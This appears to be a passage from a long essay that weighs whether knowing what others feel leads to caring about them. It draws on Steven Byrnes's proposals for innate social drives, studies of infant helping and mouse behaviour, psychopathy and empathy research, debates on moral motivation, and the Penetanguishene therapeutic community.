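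The commenter answered that the lesson doesn't have to last after it stops being useful, because being nice to people is useful in almost every environment. Byrnes thinks this describes someone who is kind while it benefits them and will "stab you in the back" when it doesn't. To explain kindness that lasts beyond that point, a theory would need people to overgeneralise, and Byrnes doubts that they do so that badly, since someone who wears a winter coat at home doesn't wear it in the tropics.

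But it is much easier to tell that you are in the tropics than to tell that a kindness will go unrewarded. Suppose that helping lowers an agent's reward by 0.2 each time, and that on 95 occasions out of 100 it later brings a reward of 1. An agent that can't tell the occasions apart learns that helping is worth 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average, so it helps every time, including the five times when it gets nothing in return.

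Now suppose the agent can notice when nobody is watching, which is true on all five unrewarded occasions and on five of the rewarded ones. When nobody is watching, helping is rewarded half the time and is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent still helps. It would stop only if being unwatched were a more reliable sign that no reward would follow. For example, if nobody was watching on just one of the rewarded occasions, helping unwatched would be worth 1/6 − 0.2, or about −0.03.

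So kindness learned from selfish rewards could extend to many cases where helping brings the agent no reward, without foolish overgeneralising. The agent needn't think about the rewards, so it could want the other person to do well as a final desire. But this kindness lasts only while helping benefits the agent on average, and it disappears first when the agent would lose a lot by helping and clearly get nothing back. If the loss from helping rises to 0.6, the agent will no longer help unwatched, even with a 50% chance of a benefit. It would also become less kind as it got better at telling when helping would be rewarded.

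Another participant proposed that people in well-run societies first learn that hurting others is against their own interests, and then come to see it as wrong. This belief stops them from changing their behaviour as soon as their incentives change. Byrnes objected that most useful rules never become moral ones. Using a bookmark and wearing shoes that fit are usually sensible, but nobody feels guilty about making an exception. The participant answered that people moralise the rules they were taught in moral terms, perhaps because someone who sincerely thinks stealing is wrong is easier to trust. This explains why moral rules would be useful, but not why a child who is taught one comes to care about it. Byrnes attributes that caring to an inborn drive to follow the norms of people one admires.

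Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, proposes that humans have an inborn tendency to feel that things are good when they believe they are good. Children who heard that the "Squarefaces" were good and the "Thinfaces" bad acquired matching attitudes to these invented groups, while repeatedly pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not have this effect. A child who hears that helping is good might come to value it in the same way. This mechanism also works on food and wine, so it doesn't obviously count as a social drive. But it passes on values without supplying the initial ones, and a child could learn to value cruelty the same way.

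Carruthers also disputes the idea that unrewarded values disappear. When a sound stops predicting food, an animal stops responding to it, but pairing the sound with food just once more can restore the response immediately. The animal has apparently learned that the sound doesn't predict food *here* or *now*, without losing the old value, so "unlearned" is too strong a word. But this is weaker support for a theory of lasting concern, because a dormant value doesn't motivate anyone. A man whose affection for his mother had gone dormant wouldn't visit her in hospital, even if some new benefit could easily revive it.

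### Connecting inborn circuits to learned concepts

If lasting concern needs an inborn drive, we need to explain how that drive could work. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar because sugar activates particular receptors on the tongue, but no receptor detects that a friend is suffering. A person may learn of the suffering from a text message, using concepts of friendship and illness that she acquired during her life. Different people store these concepts in different patterns of neurons, so genes can't specify which neurons to connect to the drive.

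Suppose an acquaintance says something about politics that implies you are stupid. An inborn drive to be liked should respond, but first your brain has to connect the remark to the drive. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. Learning alone can't make this connection, because a learner needs some signal of when it is right.

Imprinting in geese shows how a crude detector might supply such a signal. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a prominent object nearby, usually its mother, and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that an inborn circuit responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains another part of the brain to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training stops when this critical period ends, and the gosling is left with a reliable detector for one particular goose. The inborn circuit's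 broad response would explain why goslings also imprint on boots and boxes.

### From a scalded hand to a reward

Byrnes proposes a more elaborate version for human sympathy in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose a woman sees her friend Ahmed scald his hand. In outline, the proposal runs:

1. Inborn circuits respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face or a voice. They switch on a signal, deep in her brain, that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
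2. Another part of her brain has learned which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. This lets the signal come on when she merely remembers Ahmed or hears news of him.
3. The signal draws her attention to Ahmed and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body.
4. Her brain has learned from her own injuries which thoughts go with pain, and the sight of Ahmed's hand sets off the same prediction. Because the person signal is on, the circuit treats the predicted pain as Ahmed's.
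5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether his pain is unpleasant or pleasant to her.
6. Her level of arousal, which reflects how much is at stake for her in dealing with him, makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

Byrnes gives no equation, but the last two steps amount roughly to:

reward = friend setting × importance × how the other person seems to feel

If the friend setting is 1, the importance is 0.5 and Ahmed's pain counts as −4, she gets a reward of −2. If he were an enemy, with a setting of −1, she would get +2 and enjoy seeing him in pain.

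The fourth step explains why experience doesn't correct her reaction the way it corrected the baby's pleasure at its sister's hugs. In Byrnes's proposal, the part of the brain that predicts pain learns only while she is attending to her own body. So when she sees Ahmed's pain, her brain uses the prediction without changing it. The spillover would need this kind of special mechanism to last.

It also matters whether the generalising happens before or after the reward signal. In Byrnes's example, an inborn circuit can detect a spider you see, but not one you only know is behind you. If the penalty comes only when the spider is visible, you might at first dislike knowing that one is behind you, because the situations are similar. But no penalty would follow, so you would learn not to mind. You could even cure your fear by shutting your eyes. If the belief that a spider is nearby can itself trigger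 the penalty, however, you will go on minding. Similarly, hearing that a distant friend is ill can be unpleasant every time, so her health continues to matter to you.

The drawback is that changing your beliefs can change your rewards. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that if someone's suffering is unpleasant to you, you can escape the feeling not only by looking away but also by persuading yourself that he is doing fine, or by coming to see him as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite human. People do all of these things, but this only weakly supports the proposal, since anyone who finds sympathy painful has a motive to avoid it, whatever produces the sympathy.

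Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces four kinds of reward, depending on the friend setting and on whether the other person is thinking about you:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

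A desire for approval needs no extra circuit. The person signal is especially strong when someone looks you in the eye or calls your name, and at that moment they are usually thinking about you. If a friend then looks pleased, you learn to want friends to be pleased *with you*. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room should therefore end up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be happy.

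Approval Reward can make people helpful without making them concerned for the people they help. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes admits that he is honest partly because thinking about lying makes him imagine getting caught. That motive might disappear in someone powerful enough never to be caught. But people also take pride in how they would look to a cartoon character, who will never find out what they did. Byrnes concludes that some of these motives can survive great differences in power, though only under certain conditions, and even then wanting to be a generous person is different from wanting the recipient to do well.

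### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of the proposal. Byrnes is nearly certain that inborn circuits detect other people and that learning extends their reach, and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the reading of feelings. Byrnes calls the circuit for compassion and spite "much more new and speculative", and oversimplified at best. Byrnes can only guess where in the brain the person signal and the friend setting are, and cites no experiment that tests the proposal as a whole.

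One of Byrnes's arguments for the reading of feelings is that he can think of no other way to build most social instincts. This argument is weak, particularly since Heyes's theory suggests another way. If a baby has linked the sound of crying to its own distress, the sound can stand for a feeling without any person signal. An inborn drive would then have to supply only the wish to help and some protection against unlearning.

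The proposal also gives ordinary rewards a large role in concern. Someone who brings you food when you are hungry becomes pleasant to think about, and Byrnes suggests that this shifts the friend setting towards "friend". Feeding might therefore influence whom a child cares about, even if it can't make the child care in the first place. This would explain why affection so often follows benefits without being merely a way to get more of them.

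Experience may be able to change even an inborn drive. Carruthers notes that bitter tastes are unpleasant from birth, yet people learn to enjoy them.

### Toddlers and dropped pegs

Very young children help strangers. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, watched 24 children aged 18 months while an adult had small accidents, such as dropping a clothes peg and failing to reach it. The adult didn't offer a reward or thank them, but 22 of the children helped at least once. They seldom fetched the peg when the adult had thrown it down on purpose, so they weren't fetching it just for fun.

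The children might have helped because they wanted credit or enjoyed taking part. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. Their pupils stayed wide when nobody helped an adult in need, but shrank about as much when someone else helped as when the child did. This is some of the best evidence for early concern, because a child who wanted only credit should be less satisfied when another person helps.

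However, an 18-month-old has already had a year and a half of social learning. *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (Dahl and colleagues, 2017) reports that encouragement and praise made infants just over a year old help more. This supports the view that children learn to help, but praise rewards only a child who likes being praised. If that liking is inborn, learning to help through praise depends on an innate social drive.

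Evidence from younger infants would be more useful, but the best-known finding has not held up. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that moved as if trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Of 28 infants aged six or ten months, 26 reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 567 infants in 37 laboratories, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and 49% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. The new study showed the scenes on video instead of with live puppets, which might have made them harder to follow. Even so, the original result is now weak evidence, and infants could like a helper without wanting the climber to succeed.

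### Mice that revive and mice that miss company

Experimenters can control what a mouse has experienced. In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025), Sun and colleagues put mice that had never met an unconscious mouse with an anaesthetised cage-mate. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then often bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue, which opened its airway and helped it wake sooner. They usually removed an object the researchers had put in its mouth. They did more of this for familiar mice than for strangers.

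It is hard to see how food or comfort could have taught them this routine. But a mouse may be born with the routine without wanting its companion to recover, much as a person can sneeze without wanting a clear nose. Byrnes raises a similar doubt about rats that choose the maze arm that also feeds a companion, since they may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. That would still be an innate social drive by the definition used here, but much simpler than the circuit Byrnes proposes for people.

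Mice also seem to need company much as they need food. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found cells in the hypothalamus that became active when a mouse was alone and less active when it rejoined others. Mice disliked having these cells switched on. Seeing, hearing and smelling other mice through a barrier did not satisfy the need, but touch did, and even a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced it somewhat. These findings resemble Harlow's with infant monkeys and have the same limitation, since a mouse that seeks soft contact may not care how the other mouse is doing.

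Parental care provides clearer evidence that an inborn circuit can produce kind behaviour. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When Wu and colleagues (2014) switched on a particular group of cells in the hypothalamus, these males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead (*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*). The males had not been rewarded for grooming pups, so the change came from a circuit that was already there. Such a circuit could detect pups directly by their distinctive smell and call, which is much easier than responding to a text message about a friend.

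## What psychopathy shows about knowing and caring

If concern depends on an innate social drive, someone born without that drive could understand other people well and still not care about them. Many philosophers and psychologists treat psychopaths as real examples of such people. The research supports part of this view, but people with the diagnosis differ less from everyone else than their reputation suggests.

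### Who counts as a psychopath

Most of the best-known studies recruit men in prison and assess them with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, the usual cutoff for psychopathy is 25 or 30 out of 40. The average person scores about 4, as Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*.

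The checklist covers manipulation and lying, shallow emotion and callousness, an impulsive way of life, and crime. Only four of its 20 items are about shallow emotion and callousness. Someone who scored 0 on those four could in principle still score 32 on the other 16, which is above the threshold. That profile would be unusual, but two men with the same diagnosis can differ a lot in how callous they are.

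Researchers also give questionnaires to students and other volunteers, because psychopathic traits vary by degree in the general population. One questionnaire measures boldness, meanness and disinhibition separately, and leaves out criminal convictions. Of the three, meanness is closest to a lack of concern.

### How well psychopathic people read others

In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants in total. People with more psychopathic traits did worse at working out what others think and feel. This held for children and adults, for prisoners and volunteers, and for questions about thoughts as well as feelings. Manipulative and callous traits were linked to a larger deficit than impulsive and antisocial ones, even though manipulating people seems to require understanding them.

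Some of these tests may not measure theory of mind very well. In a common one, people choose a word for the expression shown in a photograph of someone's eyes, which may only test whether they recognise expressions. But the deficit remained when Song and colleagues included only tests that required people to think about someone else's mind.

Gillespie and Abu-Akel found the opposite in a smaller study, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*. They showed 92 healthy adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters thought, felt and intended. Participants who scored higher on meanness made fewer mistakes, mainly because they read less into what the characters did.

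However, the average meanness score was 44 out of 57, which is surprisingly high for healthy volunteers who were mostly young women. Gillespie and Abu-Akel cite one sample with similar scores but say that other samples scored lower. The scoring may have been reversed, in which case the callous participants made *more* mistakes, as Song and colleagues would predict. Until someone checks the original data, the study is weak evidence that callous people read others better.

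A larger meta-analysis, *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, covered 477 records and 142,692 people. It found these average differences from comparison groups, in standard deviations:

| | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |

People high in psychopathy therefore have more trouble sharing other people's feelings than understanding them, roughly as their reputation suggests. But both deficits are modest. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the psychopathic group has less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group, and less cognitive empathy than about 59%. The two groups' scores therefore overlap a lot.

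The figures for antisocial groups also affect how to interpret the prison studies, which often compare psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners. If prisoners in general are worse than average at understanding others, a psychopathic prisoner can do as well as other prisoners and still do worse than most people outside prison.

Passing a test also doesn't show that someone fully understands a feeling. Wonderly quotes a rapist who knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it. He said he had been scared himself, "and it wasn't unpleasant". He identified the feeling correctly but seems to have been wrong about what it was like for them. A person like this lacks some of the knowledge an ordinary person has, as well as the caring.

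### Taking someone's perspective when asked

Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested whether psychopathic people consider other people's perspectives without being told to. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* describes the experiment, in which 106 men in maximum-security prison saw a figure dressed as an inmate standing in a room with dots on its walls. The figure faced one wall, so the prisoner could sometimes see more dots than the figure could.

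Most people take longer to say how many dots they can see when a figure in the picture sees a different number, apparently because they can't help taking in his view. Men with high psychopathy scores showed hardly any of this delay, but they could answer accurately when asked how many dots the figure could see. The men who were least distracted by his view also tended to have more assault charges.

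The researchers suggest that a failure to consider others automatically may underlie psychopaths' callous behaviour. If so, understanding would contribute more to concern than the Humean picture implies, since ordinary people might care partly because they can't help noticing how things look to others. But someone who notices a stranger's fear still has to mind it, since a mugger who noticed it automatically might just threaten the victim more.

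It is also unclear whether the task measures mind-reading. A person who ignores the figure does better at counting his own dots, so psychopathic men may simply be good at ignoring whatever doesn't help with the task. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* reports that an arrow, and even a two-coloured block, caused some of the same interference as a person, though less. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports that the effect did not appear to be automatic in a simpler version of the task.

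In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013) studied feelings rather than viewpoints. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people who watched short films of one hand touching another, for example by caressing it, hitting it or pushing it away. The participants then watched the films again after being told to feel what one of the people in them felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to find which brain regions responded to first-hand experience.

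In the first viewing, these regions responded less in the psychopathic offenders than in the others. The instruction to empathise made the difference much smaller. So the offenders seem to have been capable of something like the usual response, but didn't produce it unprompted.

A larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013), had a less encouraging result. In it, 121 male prisoners viewed pictures of bodily injuries. When the 37 men with psychopathy scores of 30 or more imagined the injury happening to themselves, regions involved in pain and distress responded in the usual way. When they imagined it happening to someone else, the response was abnormal. Among these men, those with more callous and manipulative traits also had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

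That may mean that some of them enjoyed the thought of another person's pain, but the ventral striatum responds to many things besides pleasure. The tasks also differed, since Meffert's participants watched a touch and tried to feel it, while Decety's had to imagine that a pictured injury was someone else's. With only 18 psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study, we can't say which difference mattered, if any.

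Brain responses are hard to interpret even when people answer correctly. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses a study in which adolescents with conduct problems and callous traits had a weak response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while judging what cartoon characters felt. Because the researchers measured the response over the whole trial, its weakness might reflect how the adolescents reacted to the picture rather than how they judged the feeling.

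### Whether not caring comes first

These findings could mean that psychopathic people care little because they rarely think about others' minds, but it is at least as plausible that they rarely think about others' minds because they care little. Most people often find it rewarding to consider what someone else feels, because it lets them enjoy a friend's good news or avoid an embarrassing remark. After years of practice, they do it without trying. A person who found little reward in it would do it only when it was useful, and might end up slightly worse at it for lack of practice.

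This explanation fits Drayton and Meffert's results, in which people did better when someone gave them a reason to try. It also fits Song and colleagues' finding that callous and manipulative traits were associated with a larger deficit than impulsive ones. If the explanation is right, a drive to care about people affects how well a person understands them, so testing psychopathic adults can't show what understanding would have done on its own.

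If the deficit came from missed practice, it should grow with age, but Song and colleagues found no difference between children and adults. This isn't decisive, because the studies tested different people at each age, and adults may learn to work out deliberately what others understand at a glance. A better test would follow callous children for years and pay some of them for reading people accurately.

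### The case against an empathy deficit

Some critics doubt that psychopathic people have less empathy than others. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava (2025) reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with Hare's checklists. According to Palo Alto University, 89% of the studies' 1,672 results on empathy or recognising emotions showed no statistically significant relationship with psychopathy.

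The critics argue that the significant results came largely from flexible analysis. A study with several subscales, emotions and ways of dividing its participants has many opportunities to produce a significant result by chance. The critics also found a higher rate of null results in high-powered studies (89.3%) than in low-powered ones (81.5%). This is their best argument, because high-powered studies should detect a real difference more often.

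The critics also question the checklist itself. It includes callousness as an item, so an assessor who gives a high score may already have decided that the prisoner lacks empathy. If the prisoner then does as well as anyone else on a test, either the test misses something or the assessor was wrong. The critics think the assessor could well be wrong, since clinicians find remorse and empathy hard to score reliably. This matters in court, where a claim that someone lacks empathy can justify a longer sentence.

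In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues also found selective citation in research on brain structure. Reviews mentioned null findings much less often than the original studies did. Someone who read only the reviews would think psychopaths' brains were more consistently unusual than the evidence showed.

However, we should expect many null results if the differences are small. The 66 studies averaged about 87 participants. Suppose a study of that size compares two equal groups, and the real difference between them is 0.22 standard deviations, the estimate for cognitive empathy in the table above. About 83% of such studies would find no significant difference. That figure would be about 54% if the real difference were 0.40, and about 95% if there were none. A figure of 89% would fit a small real difference of about 0.15, though the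 real difference could be zero if flexible analysis explains the significant results beyond the 5% expected by chance.

Many of the studies also tested whether people could *recognise* emotions. Someone who knows what others feel but doesn't care should recognise emotions normally, so null results on those tests don't contradict the idea of such a person. Null results on affective empathy could count against it, but many of those studies relied on self-report, and a manipulative prisoner might claim more sympathy than he has.

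Reliance on questionnaires also weakens the evidence for the other side. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles on 15,016 people and found a correlation of −0.31 between psychopathy and self-reported empathy. As in the research on bullying, some of this correlation may come from how people describe themselves.

The evidence shows that psychopathy probably involves a small average deficit in affective empathy, but that a high score on the checklist does not mean a complete absence of feeling for others. It also suggests that sharing people's feelings and being concerned for them can vary separately. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* describes a study in which egocentric people had less concern for others but were about as good as anyone at understanding and sharing feelings.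 Callous people showed less concern and also shared others' feelings less.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

In an early test of moral judgement, three-year-olds said that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral.

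In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, Blair (1995) gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. The psychopaths didn't distinguish between the two kinds of rule, and they were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair thought that most children learn to avoid hurting people because they find others' distress unpleasant, and that psychopaths don't learn this because they don't find it unpleasant. On this account, psychopaths would lack what this report calls an innate social drive.

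But the psychopaths made the odd mistake of saying that nearly everything, including talking in class, was wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed. Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that one could equally conclude that they thought every rule was a moral rule.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to choose which half. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners did.

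Levy objects that this changed the question. Blair had asked what the prisoners themselves thought was wrong, but the new task could be solved by predicting what most people think. Someone can do that without sharing the view, like the anthropologist in Searle's discussion of promising. Telling prisoners how many acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Prisoners with higher scores on the checklist's emotional items still did slightly worse, although total checklist scores did not predict performance.

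Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) put their conclusion in the title *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They asked 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people from outside prison about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. The psychopaths' answers followed the same pattern as the other groups', and all three groups thought it was worse to do the harm with one's own hands than from a distance.

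With 14 psychopaths, the study could reliably detect only a large difference from the outside group, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller but still noticeable one. The experiment also didn't test whether the psychopaths cared, so that half of the paper's title relies on how psychopaths behave in general.

Later work makes a large deficit in moral judgement unlikely. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, cites a meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) of 23 studies and 4,376 people. Some tests showed slight differences, but these were "by no means robust". Larsen concludes that theories of psychopathy wrongly assume that psychopaths have *no* emotions. If their emotions are only weaker than other people's, their moral judgements should differ only by degree, and sometimes too little to measure.

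This evidence suggests that psychopathic people know which acts others consider wrong. It is weaker evidence that they believe the acts are wrong, because few of the tests can distinguish that belief from a good prediction of what other people would say. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses studies that compared people's moral judgements with what they said they would do. People with psychopathic traits might recognise that an act is wrong and choose it anyway. But saying they would do something wrong doesn't show that they would do it, and they may only be more honest than others about how they would act.

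### Whether a psychopath is an amoralist

These results matter to the dispute over motivational internalism, which ties every sincere moral judgement to some motive. Philosophers who reject this view are called externalists, and some of them think that psychopaths refute it:

1. Psychopaths judge that assault is wrong.
2. They have no motive to refrain from it.
3. So a person can make a moral judgement without having the matching motive.

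The usual internalist reply denies the first step, that psychopaths make genuine moral judgments. Michael Smith, who also defended the Humean theory, says that an amoralist uses moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense. An amoralist who says that stealing is wrong means that other people call it wrong. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine cite psychopaths' peculiar use of moral language in support of this reply. Wonderly mentions one psychopath who described abducting and killing a woman, then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" to his interviewer.

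Adina Roskies answers that a person with strange or impaired moral concepts may still have moral concepts. Internalists would also make their view too easy to defend if they discounted every moral judgement that fails to motivate. They need a way to tell whether a person has made a moral judgement without relying on whether it moves him. Levy suggests that if psychopaths only track what others say, they should deny that moral rules bind them once they have nothing to gain by pretending. Nobody seems to have tested this properly.

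A comparison in Denham's *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (2011) makes the reply more plausible. Someone who can't see what a painting depicts could still correctly identify a tree every time, using a rule book to work it out from the positions of lines and colours. Denham thinks psychopaths know about morality in something like this way. Following the philosopher Iris Murdoch, Denham argues that ordinary people see what matters to others directly, and that seeing it already moves them.

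The comparison may work for some psychopaths, but it depends on their being very different from other people. If they differ mainly by degree, many of them presumably see the tree, just less vividly.

The second step is also doubtful. A man who commits an assault may have had some motive not to, which his anger outweighed. Internalism requires only *some* motive, and people who aren't psychopaths also do things they think are wrong. To refute internalism, we would need someone whose moral judgement didn't motivate him at all, and weakened emotions don't show that a psychopath is such a person.

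Other internalists accept that the motive can be missing, but only in someone who is irrational. Kennett and Heidi Maibom argue that psychopaths fail in practical reason generally, not only in morality. Robert Hare describes one who wanted to buy beer on his way to a party but found that he had forgotten his wallet. Going home for it would have been a much better way of getting the beer, but he robbed a petrol station with a piece of wood instead and badly hurt the attendant.

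This describes some psychopaths well, but *Executive functions in psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of planning, self-control and similar abilities in 50 studies of 5,694 people, found only small deficits, which were linked to impulsive and antisocial traits. Boldness and similar traits were linked to no deficit, and sometimes to a slight advantage. So the man with the piece of wood may have been irrational because he was impulsive, while a callous person who plans carefully might not be irrational in this way. Kennett could reply that practical reason also includes reflecting on whether one's desires are worth having, which these tests don't measure.

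Internalism is about moral judgements, so even if it is true, it doesn't give the watcher in the ice cream queue a motive. If Smith and Levy are right, many psychopaths know that hurting people hurts, but this knowledge produces neither a moral judgement nor a motive. Only Denham's and Murdoch's version avoids this conclusion, because on that version psychopaths don't fully grasp the facts.

### Frontal brain damage

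In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argued that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, is a better counterexample to internalism than psychopathy. People who suffer this damage as adults have already led ordinary moral lives, so when they say that something is wrong, we have less reason to suspect that they never learned what the word means.

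The best-known of these patients, EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. Afterwards, he still did well on intelligence tests and reasoned normally about hypothetical moral problems, but he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, couldn't keep a job, and divorced twice. Other people sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures, but patients like him tend not to. Roskies took the missing response as evidence that their moral judgements no longer motivated them.

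EVR's difficulties weren't mainly moral, though. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner, and he harmed himself more than anyone else. An internalist who makes an exception for irrational people can say that EVR was irrational. A small sweat response is also indirect evidence of low motivation, since people can be motivated to return a borrowed umbrella without sweating. EVR might have wanted to do the right thing but been unable to settle on a plan.

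Such patients' judgements aren't always normal either. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that six people with this damage were more willing than others to approve of personally harming someone to save several lives. Their judgements about milder cases were ordinary. So the damage may have changed some of what they believed, as well as how much their beliefs moved them.

The age at which brain damage occurs seems to matter. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had damaged the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they behaved badly and didn't learn from the consequences, but they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, which he did not. Both had grown up in stable homes. With only two people, we can't be sure why they differed from EVR, but perhaps children need working emotions to learn about morality, even if adults can remember what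 they learned without them.

EVR's case suggests that knowing what is right isn't enough to keep a person properly motivated once whatever normally supports motivation is gone. This fits the motivational claim, but it doesn't show that the missing support was social, because he could no longer be guided by his own interests or other people's.

### What psychopaths still want from people

Psychopaths are a poor model of an agent with no innate social drive, because they want a great deal from other people. The checklist includes superficial charm and grandiose self-worth, and boldness includes enjoying being in charge. Denham describes Dan, a media personality whom others found lively and entertaining, but who noticed at his best friend's funeral that he felt nothing. Someone indifferent to people would be unlikely to choose that career, unless he only wanted the money.

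So Dan may have lacked concern but still enjoyed being admired. In Byrnes's proposal, concern and the enjoyment of admiration come from different rewards. No experiment has measured these drives separately in psychopaths, so this is speculation, but it would explain why some of them work so hard to impress people they don't care about.

The social motives that psychopaths still have could also make them crueller than an agent with none. Someone who wants to dominate others has a reason to humiliate them, while an agent that wanted only food and comfort would have no reason to do so unless it got more food or comfort that way. We therefore can't use the harm that psychopaths do to estimate how such an agent would behave.

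Psychopathy is useful evidence on the motivational claim, but it isn't decisive. Some callous people can clearly tell what others feel when they try, and this doesn't make them kind. Like the skilled bullies, they show that ordinary theory of mind doesn't guarantee concern. This doesn't refute McDowell or Murdoch, who can reply that the rapist puzzled by fear was missing part of the truth.

Psychopathy gives less support to the developmental claim. Blair's explanation, that psychopaths don't find other people's distress unpleasant, would support it if the difference were inborn. But many psychopaths also seem to feel less fear for themselves and are slow to change what they are doing when it starts to go badly. Someone like that would learn less from *any* unpleasant experience, including a scolding or the loss of a friend, so he should end up callous even if people learn concern from ordinary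 rewards and punishments. A child who doesn't mind when another child cries and a child who doesn't mind when a parent is angry with him could get the same score on the psychopathy checklist as adults.

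## Whether callous people can be taught to care

If learning what other people feel could create concern, teaching callous people about others' feelings should make them kinder. Clinicians have tried this with violent offenders and with children.

People who think that understanding leads to concern expect good lessons in reading others to teach callous people to care. A Humean expects the lessons to work only on people who already want something the new knowledge helps them achieve. In the earlier ice cream example, a man who learns to read Ahmed better may start to help him if he already gives Ahmed's pleasure some weight. Otherwise, he can use the lesson only to get other things he wants.

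Most callous people probably give other people's feelings some weight, since their average deficit in affective empathy is modest. If some of them improve after being taught what others want, that wouldn't settle whether such learning can move someone who lacks any social drive. If they don't improve, that wouldn't settle much either, because the lessons may not have taught them anything. It would be more informative if callous people learned to understand others better and then treated them worse, which is how many people interpret the best-known study of treatment for psychopaths.

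### The programme at Penetanguishene

In the 1960s, a secure psychiatric hospital at Penetanguishene, Ontario, set up a *therapeutic community*, a programme in which patients live together and act as each other's therapists. It aimed to help mentally disordered offenders develop empathy and a sense of responsibility for one another. In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with untreated offenders, most of whom had gone to prison. They matched the groups on age, criminal history and the offence that led to their detention, scored the men on Hare's checklist, and followed them for more than ten years on average.

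Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the percentages who reoffended:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths, any offence | 90% | 87% |
| Psychopaths, violent offence | 55% | 77% |
| Other men, any offence | 58% | 44% |
| Other men, violent offence | 39% | 22% |

Hare thought most therapy gives psychopaths little more than fresh excuses and "new insights into human vulnerability". If that is what happened here, the treated psychopaths used their knowledge of other people to exploit them.

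But the men went through much more than lessons in empathy. They couldn't refuse to take part or drop out, and other patients ran most of the programme with little professional supervision. Patients had to spend up to two weeks naked together in a "total encounter capsule", where food came through tubes in the walls. The programme also gave psychopathic patients LSD, alcohol and other drugs to break down their glibness and hostility. A man might come out more violent for reasons unrelated to what he learned about feelings.

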